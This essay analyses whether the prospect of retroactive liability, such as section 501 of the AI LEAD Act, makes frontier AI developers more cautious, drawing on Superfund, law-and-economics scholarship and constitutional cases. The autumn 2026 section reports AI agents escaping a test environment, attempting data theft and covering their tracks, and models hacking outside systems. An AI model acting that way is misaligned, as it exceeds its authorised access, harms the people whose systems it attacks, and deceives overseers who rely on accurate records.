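# Does the prospect of retroactive liability make frontier AI developers more cautious?

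## What is retroactive liability, and could AI developers face it?

Retroactive liability is a duty to pay for past conduct under a rule that lawmakers adopted afterward. Most liability rules apply only to conduct after they take effect, but governments have made exceptions, most famously to make companies pay for old hazardous waste. The issue matters for artificial intelligence because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) already sell their systems to the public, while legislators are still arguing about who should pay for the harm AI systems cause. A developer that expects a later Congress to make it pay for what it does today has a reason to take more care now, but also to look for ways to avoid paying.

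Liability is retroactive when the rule that imposes it was made after the conduct it covers. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026. In 2027 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) running on that model breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down. In 2028 Congress passes a statute that makes developers pay for such damage, and in 2029 the hospital sues. If the court applies the 2028 statute, the liability is retroactive, because no such duty existed when the company decided how thoroughly to test the model. If the hospital wins under a rule that already existed in 2026, the liability is ordinary, even though the company pays three years after the release, because nearly all liability is imposed after the conduct.

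The case is harder if Congress acts early in 2027, shortly before the break-in. The harm then comes after the law, but the release came before it, so liability for the release is retroactive. A company that runs the model on its own servers can patch it or switch it off once the statute passes. Keeping it online after that is new conduct under a known rule. A company that has published the model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone can download and run, can't patch or switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

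Court decisions fall between ordinary and retroactive liability. When a judge rules for the first time that an old duty of care covers AI agents, the ruling normally binds the parties to that case, even though they acted before it was made. Formally, the judge has only found what the law already was, but the effect on the company may be much like that of a new statute applied to its past conduct. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle such cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. AI developers therefore already face this milder form of the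 risk, whatever Congress does.

Liability rules differ in how much fault they require and in who pays. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Under limited liability, a firm's owners, including a parent company, normally lose no more than they invested. Cost recovery lets the government reclaim public money from firms when it spent that money on harm they caused.

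### Superfund, the model case

The standard example of retroactive liability is the US Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) of 1980, commonly called Superfund after the trust fund it created. Congress passed it after chemicals from a dump that had closed in the 1950s seeped into homes at Love Canal, in New York State. Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency can clean up a contaminated site with money from the fund and then sue the responsible parties for the cost, or order them to do the work themselves. Those parties are also liable for damage to natural resources such as rivers and fisheries. The act doesn't provide damages for people who fell ill from the waste, who have to sue under other law, usually state law.

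Superfund makes the present owner or operator of a site liable, along with whoever owned or operated it when the dumping took place. It also covers the companies that arranged for the disposal, usually the manufacturers whose waste it was, and the hauliers who chose the site. Courts have interpreted this liability as strict, and as joint and several when they find no reasonable basis for dividing the harm. A manufacturer that lawfully sent a few truckloads of waste to a dump in 1965 could in principle owe the cost of cleaning up the entire site.

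That manufacturer's position shows why the law counts as retroactive. Its liability section never uses the word, but judges inferred from the wording that it covers past conduct. The section uses the past tense for people who "arranged" for disposal. Congress also barred claims for natural-resource damage that occurred wholly before the act, but not claims for cleanup costs. In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court applied the act to drums of waste buried in a trench on a Missouri farm in 1971.

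Some judges have preferred to call the duty a present one, since the old waste was still leaking after 1980 and somebody had to stop it. That reasoning would not fit most AI harm well. A hack or a fraud that ended before a statute passed leaves nothing to stop, so a law that imposed liability for it would be plainly retroactive. Downloadable weights that still circulate are more like the old waste, because they can keep causing harm after the statute passes.

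### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Senate, has an openly retroactive clause. Its sponsors are Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. Part of its approach comes from a model bill of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

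Section 501 would apply the act to "any liability action commenced on or after the date of enactment", even if the harm or the conduct that caused it came earlier. Under that rule, the hospital in the example above could sue under the 2028 statute in 2029, even though the release and the break-in both happened before the statute was enacted.

Under the bill, a claimant has four years to sue, starting when he or she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If the bill took effect on 1 January 2027, someone who had learned of an injury at any time since the start of 2023 could sue that day. Someone who discovered an old injury later would have longer, and the bill sets no limit on the age of the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so claims could cover nearly the whole commercial history of modern chatbots.

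A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate warnings, broke an explicit promise about the product, or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so arguing that nobody meant the model to learn hacking would not help a developer much. Liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is strict, meaning the developer would have to pay even if it "exercised all possible care".

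The choice of liability standard matters more for past conduct than for new conduct. A failure-to-warn claim succeeds only if the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that behaved sensibly by the standards of 2023 can therefore use that as a defence against this claim, but not against the strict-liability claim. The claimant must still prove the defect under strict liability.

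The bill is more lenient than Superfund in other respects. It provides for joint and several liability when the developer and the deployer (the business that puts the system to use) are both at fault, but it limits each one's liability to the harm its own conduct caused, which removes most of the effect of joint liability. It also contains no express right to recover public spending. However, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the claimant may collect from the deployer instead.

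The sponsors defend the bill as an incentive. In a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the bill would stop companies from treating safety as "a secondary concern" behind getting a product to market. The committee's longer *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* restates section 501 without giving a reason for it. This omission matters because a bill passed in 2028 can make a developer test more carefully in 2026 only if the developer expected it.

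Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and reviving section 501 would then require a new bill. Durbin, who did not run for re-election, leaves the Senate the same day.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

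Liability drew more attention in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. In the most discussed incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents at the end of that month, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes how senators of both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability. Ohm urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

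The result was the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Roll Call described the bill as forthcoming early on 1 October; by that evening, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two had introduced it. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. That is close to a negligence standard. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

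In early October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

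Neither proposal appears to be retroactive, though the evidence is limited. Press accounts of both describe who would pay and under what liability standard, but mention no effective date. American courts presume that a statute applies only to future conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were not crimes at the time. Without a clause like section 501, neither bill would apply to the hacks that prompted them. Neither had become law by December 2026, and both face the same January deadline.

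Another group of senators discussed a different approach in September, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power would cover developers' current practices and would not make anyone liable for past conduct. It also had not become law by December.

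The European Union's revised product liability rules set a different cutoff from section 501. They start on 9 December 2026 and apply only to products that reach the market after that day, so a developer can read them before deciding what to release. The rules cover software and impose strict liability for defects. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts their start date with the American debate.

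### The administration's position

The Trump administration has come to favour liability over new safety rules. It was less supportive of liability in March 2026, when the White House used its national policy framework to urge Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers liable when third parties misuse their tools, according to The Fulcrum. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted by Stanciuc). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers product liability to a system in which the government approves models. The two positions can coexist, since a company could be liable for what its model does unprompted but not for a criminal's misuse of it.

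Eastland makes clear that Bessent and Sacks are defending *existing* liability law, which does not commit them to supporting a retroactive statute. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. The administration was still taking this approach in the autumn, leaving it largely to the courts to decide what the duty required.

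Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an AI agent did something for which a person would be prosecuted, as Stanciuc reports. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) says companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation and thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules. If Weil is right, a large loss could leave victims with nobody to sue. Legislatures are most tempted to impose liability retroactively in that situation, as Congress did after Love Canal.

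A frontier developer that takes this possibility seriously can spend more on precautions, such as testing for longer, setting tighter limits on what its agents may do, and releasing models more slowly. It can also restructure so that a company with few assets for claimants to take does the risky work. It can lobby against the rule or for a bill that grants it immunity. Or it can withdraw, by keeping a model off the market or leaving a jurisdiction. These responses compete for the same money and attention, and the threat of liability does little for safety if it mostly leads developers to hire lawyers and set up subsidiaries.

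## Why would a rule that does not exist yet change behaviour today?

A company that releases a model in 2026 will face the consequences for years, under whatever laws Congress passes in that time. If it thinks Congress may later charge it for harm the model causes, that possible charge is already a cost of the release. The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow turned this observation into the standard economic case for retroactive liability in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about government action is much like other uncertainty, and that firms should usually deal with it themselves, as they do with shifts in demand or technology.

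### Legal change as a risk

The argument begins with the claim that ordinary laws can have much the same effect as retroactive ones. Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003), a later restatement of the argument, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If Congress changes the tax on future returns after one year, the change still affects twenty-nine of the thirty years, so the investor gains little from the law being officially prospective. Michael Graetz, a Yale law professor whose earlier work Kaplow built on, called the usual distinction "illusory" in *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985), because any change in economic law alters the value of things people already own. In the same way, a 2028 statute that covered only future harm would change the value of a model trained in 2026.

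Kaplow then compares legal change to a flood. People who must bear their own flood losses build less on a flood plain, and the greater the danger, the less they build. If the government promises to pay half the losses, builders ignore that half and build too much. Similarly, a firm whose product may turn out to be harmful will make less of it from the start if it expects to lose its investment when the government bans the product. If it expects compensation, it has less reason to hold back.

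Compensation is one form of transition relief, which protects people who acted under the old rule. Lawmakers can also exempt existing products (grandfathering) or delay the new rule. All three weaken the incentive to adapt early. Kaplow considers compensation the least bad of them when a product is dangerous, because the product still leaves the market. An exemption lets existing producers keep selling it, and a delay can let new producers start selling it too.

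So far the argument supports only applying new rules at once and without relief. Kaplow extends it to harm done before the rule, in cases where the hazard existed all along but the government discovered it late. A firm that expects only a ban starting on the day of discovery will ignore the earlier harm when it decides how much to produce. If it expects to pay for the earlier harm too, it will count all the harm. The firm doesn't need to know that its product is dangerous, because it can act on the probability, and it also has a reason to investigate.

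This reasoning doesn't cover harm that arises only because the world changes. Kaplow's example is a product that interferes with a technology invented later. Holding the maker liable for the years before the invention would punish it for production that hurt nobody. But the reasoning does cover much of the AI harm that worries legislators, because that harm doesn't depend on a later change. An agent that can break into a hospital's computers can do so whether or not Congress knows about it.

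Kaplow assumes that firms know in advance how the government will treat past conduct and believe it will keep to that policy. He also assumes that the new rule is good. If developers expect a foolish rule, they may drop a useful product. Kaplow answers that the argument still holds on average, in weaker form, if governments are right more often than wrong.

### The defence of reliance

The most common objection is that a company that obeyed the law was entitled to rely on it. Graetz and Kaplow both consider this circular. Investors expect protection largely because governments have usually given it, and they would stop expecting it if governments stopped, so these expectations can't settle what the policy should be. Graetz allowed for relief when the losses are very large, partly because the losers might otherwise block a worthwhile reform.

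David Hasen, a law professor then at Penn State, accepts the point about circularity but thinks reliance has a better foundation. In *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, Hasen (2010) argues that the comparison with floods assumes what it is supposed to prove. No one chooses when a flood happens, but a legislature chooses the date from which its rule applies, so the comparison can't be used to decide what that date should be.

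Hasen's deeper argument is that retroactive laws lack voters' consent. Voters elect a legislature to make the law for a certain period, so a later legislature that rewrites the law for that period uses a power voters gave to someone else. If this were routine, nobody could be sure what law they were living under. Kaplow wants firms to manage legal risk through markets, but Hasen thinks routine retroactivity would undermine those markets because they depend on stable contracts and property rights.

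Hasen is more selective about protecting people who relied on the old law when a new law applies only to the future but hurts existing investments. He compares some laws to conditional promises. If Congress offers a tax break to people who buy municipal bonds and later simply changes its mind, it should protect those who accepted the offer. If it withdraws the break because circumstances have changed, such as when it urgently needs revenue, the investors took that risk. Hasen also accepts judges applying new interpretations to past conduct, since a court usually chooses among a few readings that both sides could have foreseen.

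The argument from a promise gives AI developers little help unless lawmakers encouraged the risky conduct itself. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to hold developers liable for misuse by third parties, but nobody could rely on that advice as law. The argument from consent is stronger, and it applies directly to section 501 of the AI LEAD Act, which would cover harm that occurred before its enactment. But that argument concerns whether Congress should pass such a clause. A developer that considers the clause illegitimate still has reason to prepare for it if it expects Congress to pass it and the courts to enforce it.

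### Wrong guesses and missing insurance

Matthew Adler shares Kaplow's view that policy should aim at people's welfare but doubts his conclusion. In *Legal Transitions* (2003), Adler imagines an official who keeps a list of banned foods and drugs and will fine companies retroactively when the list changes. Companies then follow the list they expect, which may differ from the one the official later adopts. They might withdraw a good product and keep selling a bad one, and the result could be worse than if they had followed the old list. This can happen even if everyone is rational, because reasonable people start from different beliefs and read the same evidence differently.

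A developer could easily guess wrong about which harms Congress will punish. Suppose it expects Congress to punish companies whose models help people build biological weapons, and spends its safety budget on preventing that. If Congress instead punishes companies whose agents hack, the threat of liability will have led the developer to spend the money on the wrong risk. The problem is worst for detailed rules about conduct. Under strict liability, the developer only has to guess which kinds of harm it will have to pay for, not which safeguards Congress will demand.

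Adler adds that many people dislike retroactive punishment, and that some would feel anxious about it beforehand or angry afterwards. Whether this counts against retroactive punishment depends on what welfare is. If welfare means getting what one prefers, a strong enough dislike could outweigh the benefit of better incentives. The dislike alone counts for little if welfare means having things that are objectively good for a person, such as health or knowledge, though the distress might still matter. Adler concludes that the case for retroactivity is "less robust than its proponents suggest".

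Kaplow also expected private insurance to spread much of the risk of legal change. Steven Shavell, his colleague at Harvard, looked for such insurance and found very little. *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell, 2014) explains that a new law tends to affect all policyholders at once. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover against a 1% chance of a new law needs $1 billion in reserve, because it will pay either nothing or the full amount. It needs only about $12 million for the same amount of cover against car theft, with a 1% chance per car, because the cars won't all be stolen together.

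Shavell concludes that if people are risk averse (willing to give something up to avoid uncertainty) and can't insure, the law should change less than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. In that case, damages under a new strict-liability rule should be lower than the harm. But he notes an exception, which is that ordinary liability insurance does cover many changes in liability rules, because only the policyholders who cause harm make claims. The protection is incomplete, since insurers can raise premiums, exclude the new risk or cancel the policy at renewal.

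The argument is also weaker for large companies with many shareholders. Kaplow treats them as roughly indifferent to risk, because each shareholder has only a small part of their wealth at stake. This fits Google's parent company, Alphabet, better than it fits a young developer owned by a few founders and investors.

### Old equipment and new rules

Shavell (2008) had already shown, in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, that whether exempting past conduct is a mistake depends on the type of rule, although Kaplow's argument makes it look like a mistake in general. His example is a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, in line with the rules of the time. A better and cheaper scrubber then comes on the market. Anyone building a new factory should install it, but the old factory would have to pay the full price for a small improvement, since its existing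 scrubber already removes part of the pollution.

In Shavell's example, a firm has a safety device that leaves a 7% chance of an accident, and it then learns that an accident would do $700,000 of harm. A new device would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 5%. That would reduce expected harm by only $14,000 (2% of $700,000), so the firm should keep the old device. If the harm turned out to be $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4%, expected harm would fall by $27,000 and the firm should switch. Requiring every firm to switch in the first case would waste money, so an exemption for existing firms makes sense there.

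This holds only for durable precautions, which keep working after the firm has paid for them. Checking a storage tank for leaks costs the same this year however often the firm checked it last year. The firm can start checking more often at once, so it has no grounds for an exemption. For a frontier developer, retraining a model with a safer method is a durable precaution, like replacing the scrubber, while monitoring agents as they work is like checking the tank. If a new rule required both, only the retraining would give the developer a plausible reason to ask for an exemption.

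Durability also affects how much a firm should spend at the start. The firm will probably keep its first device after the facts become clearer, so that device will often protect people in both periods. Shavell shows that the firm should therefore buy more protection initially than the expected harm in the first period alone would justify.

Strict liability makes the exemption unnecessary because the firm has to pay for whatever harm it causes. It will keep its old device if a new one would cost more than it saves in damages, and no regulator has to make that calculation. Capping the firm's damages at the level of harm people expected when it bought the old device would only weaken its reasons to be careful, both before and after the facts come out.

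Shavell therefore thinks Kaplow's criticism of exemptions is right for strict liability but misleading for negligence and regulation. If the state already prescribes which scrubber to install, the firm's guesses about future law can't change its choice. This reply has less force for AI. Congress has not prescribed how frontier developers must test or contain their models, so expectations about future liability can still influence many of their decisions.

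Shavell also answers the worry that the prospect of stricter rules will scare firms away from useful activities. A firm that meets a legal standard normally doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it tends to do too much of the harmful activity. Discouraging some of that activity is therefore an improvement, provided that the new standard is sensible. The case for making a firm pay for harm it did before the rule existed rests instead on Kaplow's argument about hazards that were there all along.

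### What a precaution is worth to the company

These arguments explain why a future rule could affect a company today, but not how strongly. For a rule of strict liability, the effect on a single precaution can be written as a product of five numbers:

**Private return = (fall in probability of harm) × (damages) × (chance the rule is adopted) × (chance the harm is traced and proved) × (discount factor)**

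The discount factor converts money the company would pay later into its value today. At 10% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 62 cents now.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm soon afterwards. For $50 million, it could run tests and add safeguards that cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The benefit to society is twice the cost, so the developer ought to take these precautions.

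The developer sees a much smaller benefit. It puts the chance that Congress will adopt a retroactive rule at 50%, and the chance that a claimant could trace the harm to its model and prove the case at 80%. It would pay five years after the harm. Its return is:

0.01 × $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.62 ≈ $25 million

That is half the cost of the precaution, so a company that looks only at its own expected profit will decline. The obvious remedy is to make the rule more likely, but in this example even certainty would not quite be enough:

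| What the developer expects | Private return | Takes the $50 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | $25 million | No |
| Same, but payment without delay | $40 million | No |
| Same as base, but adoption certain | Just under $50 million | No, narrowly |
| Same as base, but adoption and proof both certain | $62 million | Yes |

In the base example, the threat still prompts some precautions. The developer keeps about a quarter of the benefit to society, so it will take any precaution that prevents at least four dollars of expected harm for each dollar it costs. If the same tests and safeguards cost $20 million, it would pay for them. A weak threat can therefore lead a developer to take cheap precautions but skip expensive ones that are also worth having.

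The developer should care about how likely Congress is to adopt the rule *if the harm happens*, because without harm it would owe nothing. That chance is probably higher than the chance of adoption in general, since disasters prompt legislation, as Love Canal did. A developer that looks only at how slowly Congress passes bills in a quiet year will underestimate its risk.

The formula also includes only the liability that the future rule would add. If a court would make the developer pay the same damages under existing law, the new rule gives it no further reason to be careful. The formula also assumes that the developer has at least $10 billion to pay with.

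Under a negligence rule, the developer might gain more from the precaution, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing even if the harm occurred. But it would have to guess in 2026 what a court will consider reasonable several years later, and Adler worries about this kind of guess.

### Surprises and flat charges

If nobody foresaw a rule, it can't have influenced the conduct it punishes. In the formula, the firm put the chance of adoption at zero when it made its decision, so the whole product is zero. Superfund, which Congress passed in 1980, could not have made a manufacturer more careful in 1965 if it sent waste to a dump with no thought of a future cleanup law. Making the manufacturer pay may still be justified as a way to fund the cleanup, but that justification is separate from deterrence.

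The same distinction applies within the period that the AI LEAD Act would cover. Developers have been able to take section 501 into account since the bill was introduced in September 2025. The bill can't have affected what they released in 2023, although some may have expected Congress to pass a similar law eventually.

A surprise charge can affect *later* decisions, because other companies see it and wonder whether they are next. This effect can be unwelcome, as with the capital levy Kaplow discusses, in which a government seizes all the country's capital once and promises never to do it again. If nobody expected the levy and everybody believes the promise, it raises money without discouraging saving or investment. In practice, investors will not readily trust a government that has done this, and the lost investment may cost more than the levy raised.

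A later rule may also fail to encourage caution if it charges companies for something other than harm. Suppose Congress decides in 2028 to charge developers in proportion to their past revenue, or to the computing power they used for training. Two developers with the same revenue would owe the same amount under the revenue charge, even if one had spent $50 million on safeguards and the other nothing, so expecting the charge would give neither a reason to buy safeguards.

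Such a charge can still discourage activity. If a developer sees a 50% chance of a 5% levy on its revenue, it expects to lose 2.5% of that revenue, before discounting. It may then drop a product whose profit margin is below 2.5%, or train fewer models. This lowers the risk if the abandoned products were dangerous, but the levy applies equally to harmless ones. Kaplow distinguishes a good rule from a capital levy on this basis. People who expect the government to seize dangerous assets will acquire fewer of them, while the expectation that it will seize all assets leads people to produce less of everything.

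A charge that isn't based on actual harm can still reward care if it follows the risk closely enough. Shavell notes that a pollution tax equal to the expected harm gives firms the same incentives as strict liability, because a firm that pollutes less pays less. To charge AI developers in a comparable way, the government would have to estimate how dangerous each model is with its safeguards. Revenue and computing power are much easier to measure, but neither falls when a developer makes the same model safer.

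## Can a government make the threat believable?

Even a charge that closely tracks harm will change a developer's conduct only if the developer expects the government to impose it. But once companies have acted, a government often no longer wants to carry out the policy it wanted them to expect. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in 1977 with a flood plain, the setting Kaplow later used. A government that wants the land left empty should declare that it will never build levees there. Once people have built houses, however, it will want to protect them, and people who foresee this go ahead and build.

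A government that threatens to make AI developers pay can break its word by taking more than it announced or by forgiving the debt.

### Taking more than announced

Logue (1996), in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, challenged Graetz and Kaplow's case against transition relief. Logue wrote about tax breaks that Congress offers to encourage investment. Once people have invested, Congress can repeal the break and still have the investment, which Logue calls opportunistic. Investors who expect this will ask for a bigger break at the start. Logue calls the extra a default premium, and it works like the higher interest that lenders charge a risky borrower. The proposed remedy is precommitment, in which the government would guarantee in advance that people who invest under a tax break keep it after repeal, just as it honours its contracts.

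The nearest equivalent for AI would be a promise of immunity. Suppose Congress offers to waive liability for any developer that runs a demanding set of tests on its models. The tests cost $50 million and the waiver would save the developer $80 million in expected damages, so the developer should accept. But if the developer sees a 50% chance that Congress will cancel the waiver after an accident, the waiver is worth only $40 million to it, which is less than the tests cost. Congress would have to waive at least $100 million of expected damages to get the same tests.

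A government can also collect more than it threatened to. If it charges the company responsible for a $10 billion disaster $15 billion, other developers will become more careful, and perhaps too cautious to release useful models. But if the extra money comes from companies regardless of what they did, it weakens the incentive to take care, as a flat levy would. After a disaster, the company responsible may be unable to pay while a careful rival still can, and voters who want the victims compensated may not mind which company pays.

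Logue accepts that retroactivity may be efficient when Congress corrects an obvious drafting error or changes tax rates for everyone. Another legal scholar, Saul Levmore, had defended occasional surprise retroactive taxes. Logue agrees that these taxes can have benefits but thinks the benefits are easy to overstate.

### Forgiving the debt

When the country depends on a company, the bigger problem may be that the government will forgive its liability. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal law limited the airlines' liability for the hijacked planes to their insurance cover and set up a public fund for the victims. Congress feared that lawsuits would bankrupt the airlines. In 2008 it gave telephone companies retroactive immunity in about forty lawsuits over their part in warrantless government surveillance. The intelligence agencies wanted the companies to keep cooperating.

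Frontier developers could end up in a similar position. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all rely on a company's models, a judgment large enough to close the company would also hurt its customers. In the earlier example, a precaution that prevented $100 million of expected harm was worth about $25 million to the developer. If the developer also sees a 40% chance that Congress would forgive the liability, the precaution is worth only about $15 million. Forgiveness is most likely after the largest disasters, where precautions matter most. The prospect of forgiveness also gives a company some reason to make itself indispensable.

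Political support for liability can also change quickly, as it did within the Trump administration between March and September 2026. A developer deciding how long to test a model can't assume that the government's current position will last until somebody is harmed.

Congress can't make the threat believable by banning later changes to the law, because a later Congress can repeal the ban. A contract is more binding. Laitos, in *Legislative Retroactivity*, cites *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may owe damages for changing the rules if it accepted the risk of that change by contract. A contract can therefore make a promise of leniency more credible, but not a threat, because no developer would sue the government for failing to punish it.

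A clear warning can work better. In December 2004 the British government said it would legislate against new schemes for avoiding tax on employees' pay, and that the law would apply from the day of the announcement. Parliament passed such a law in 2006. The warning was credible because a British government normally controls Parliament, whereas two American senators who introduce a bill can't promise that Congress will pass it. Congress could remove the doubt by enacting the rule now, but liability for later conduct would then be ordinary rather than retroactive.

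### What the US Constitution allows

The US Constitution places few limits on retroactive civil liability. Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied the ban on ex post facto laws, which punish past acts, only to criminal law.

The main obstacle for civil laws is the presumption that they apply only to future conduct. Barbara Landgraf sued her employer in 1989 after a colleague sexually harassed her. She lost because the law did not yet allow damages for what she had suffered. Congress introduced such damages in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, while her appeal was pending. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to her case because Congress had not clearly told courts to do so. It held that an ordinary effective date was not a clear enough instruction.

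The history of that act shows how a retroactive clause can disappear during bargaining. In 1990 both houses passed a version that expressly covered earlier cases. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, partly because of its "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The 1991 act had no such clause. The justices thought the act's supporters had probably given up the clause to get the rest of the bill passed.

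When Congress makes clear that a law applies retroactively, the Supreme Court has usually upheld it. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal companies challenged a statute that made them pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. The Court accepted this as a reasonable way to pass the cost of the disease to the companies that had profited from the miners' work. But the justices said they would hesitate to approve retroactive liability as a deterrent, because the companies might not have known of the danger or might have relied on the law at the time.

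*United States v. Carlton* (1994) concerned a tax deduction for estates that sold shares to an employee stock-ownership plan. Congress had drafted it so loosely that an executor, Jerry Carlton, could buy shares, sell them to a plan two days later and save the estate $2.5 million in tax. A year later, Congress closed the loophole retroactively. Carlton had relied on the law as written, but the Supreme Court upheld the change because Congress had a legitimate purpose and reached back only a little over a year.

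The U.S. Supreme Court (1998) set a limit on retroactive liability in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, by five votes to four. The Coal Act of 1992 made companies pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern had left the coal business in 1965, yet the government assigned it more than 1,000 miners who had worked for it before 1966, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Four justices held that this took Eastern's property without compensation. In their view, the law put a severe burden on a few companies that could not have anticipated it, and the burden was out of proportion to their part in the problem.

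*Nontraditional Takings and the Coal Act* (1999) points out that the lower courts had relied more on the due process clause, which forbids arbitrary laws. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote against the Coal Act, also preferred that clause. The four dissenters thought the law was constitutional. Justice Stephen Breyer stressed that Eastern had to pay only for its own former employees, had drawn profits from a coal subsidiary until 1987, and had helped lead the miners to expect care in retirement.

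The split limited the decision's force. The aluminium company Alcan cited the decision to contest a Superfund claim, but the court rejected the argument. Alcan's potential bill, about $5 million, was far smaller than Eastern's, and the court linked the bill to environmental harm from Alcan's own past actions.

Section 501 of the AI LEAD Act would probably survive a court challenge too. It is explicit enough to overcome the *Landgraf* presumption. It covers only new lawsuits, so it avoids the rule against reopening final judgments, which Laitos traces to *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995). Most claims would reach back a few years, whereas the Coal Act charged Eastern for jobs that had ended at least 26 years earlier. A developer would also pay mainly for harm that its own systems caused.

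Developers' case against retroactive liability would be weakest for models released after September 2025, because by then they had warning from the bill itself. Their case would be stronger for models released in 2022 or 2023. It would also be stronger against any retroactive punitive damages, which the *Landgraf* majority thought would raise a serious constitutional question.

The sponsors defend the bill as an incentive for safety, which could cause some difficulty in court because *Turner Elkhorn* suggests that compensating victims would be a stronger legal justification for retroactive liability. Judges may still accept a reasonable purpose that Congress never stated. Section 501 is more likely to fail in Congress than in court, since its supporters could trade it away as they did the 1990 clause.

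### Tobacco and opioids

A government that wins in court still has to collect the money. In 1997 the Canadian province of British Columbia passed a law to recover from tobacco companies the cost of treating smokers, and it enacted a new version in 2000 after losing a court challenge. The new act let the province sue in its own right and prove its case with population-wide statistics. Once the province had proved certain basic facts, the companies had to show that their conduct had not caused the disease.

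The act applied to wrongs committed at any time, but the province still had to show that a company had breached a duty it already owed, such as a duty to warn smokers. The act mainly changed, retroactively, who could sue and how they could prove the harm. It was therefore milder than a law that holds companies liable for conduct that was blameless at the time.

In *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd.* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the Canadian constitution requires only criminal law to be prospective, rejecting the tobacco companies' argument that the rule of law forbids retroactive civil statutes. The other nine provinces passed laws similar to British Columbia's and sued as well.

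Payment took another twenty years. The three main Canadian manufacturers sought protection from their creditors in 2019, after losing an appeal in a class action by Quebec smokers. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, of which the provinces and territories will get more than C$24 billion in instalments. British Columbia's share is about C$3.6 billion. The provinces had claimed more than C$500 billion, so they will recover about 5% of what they sought, some seventy years after the earliest conduct. Such claims are partly negotiating positions, though, and the settlement may cover more than 5% of the harm that the provinces could have proved.

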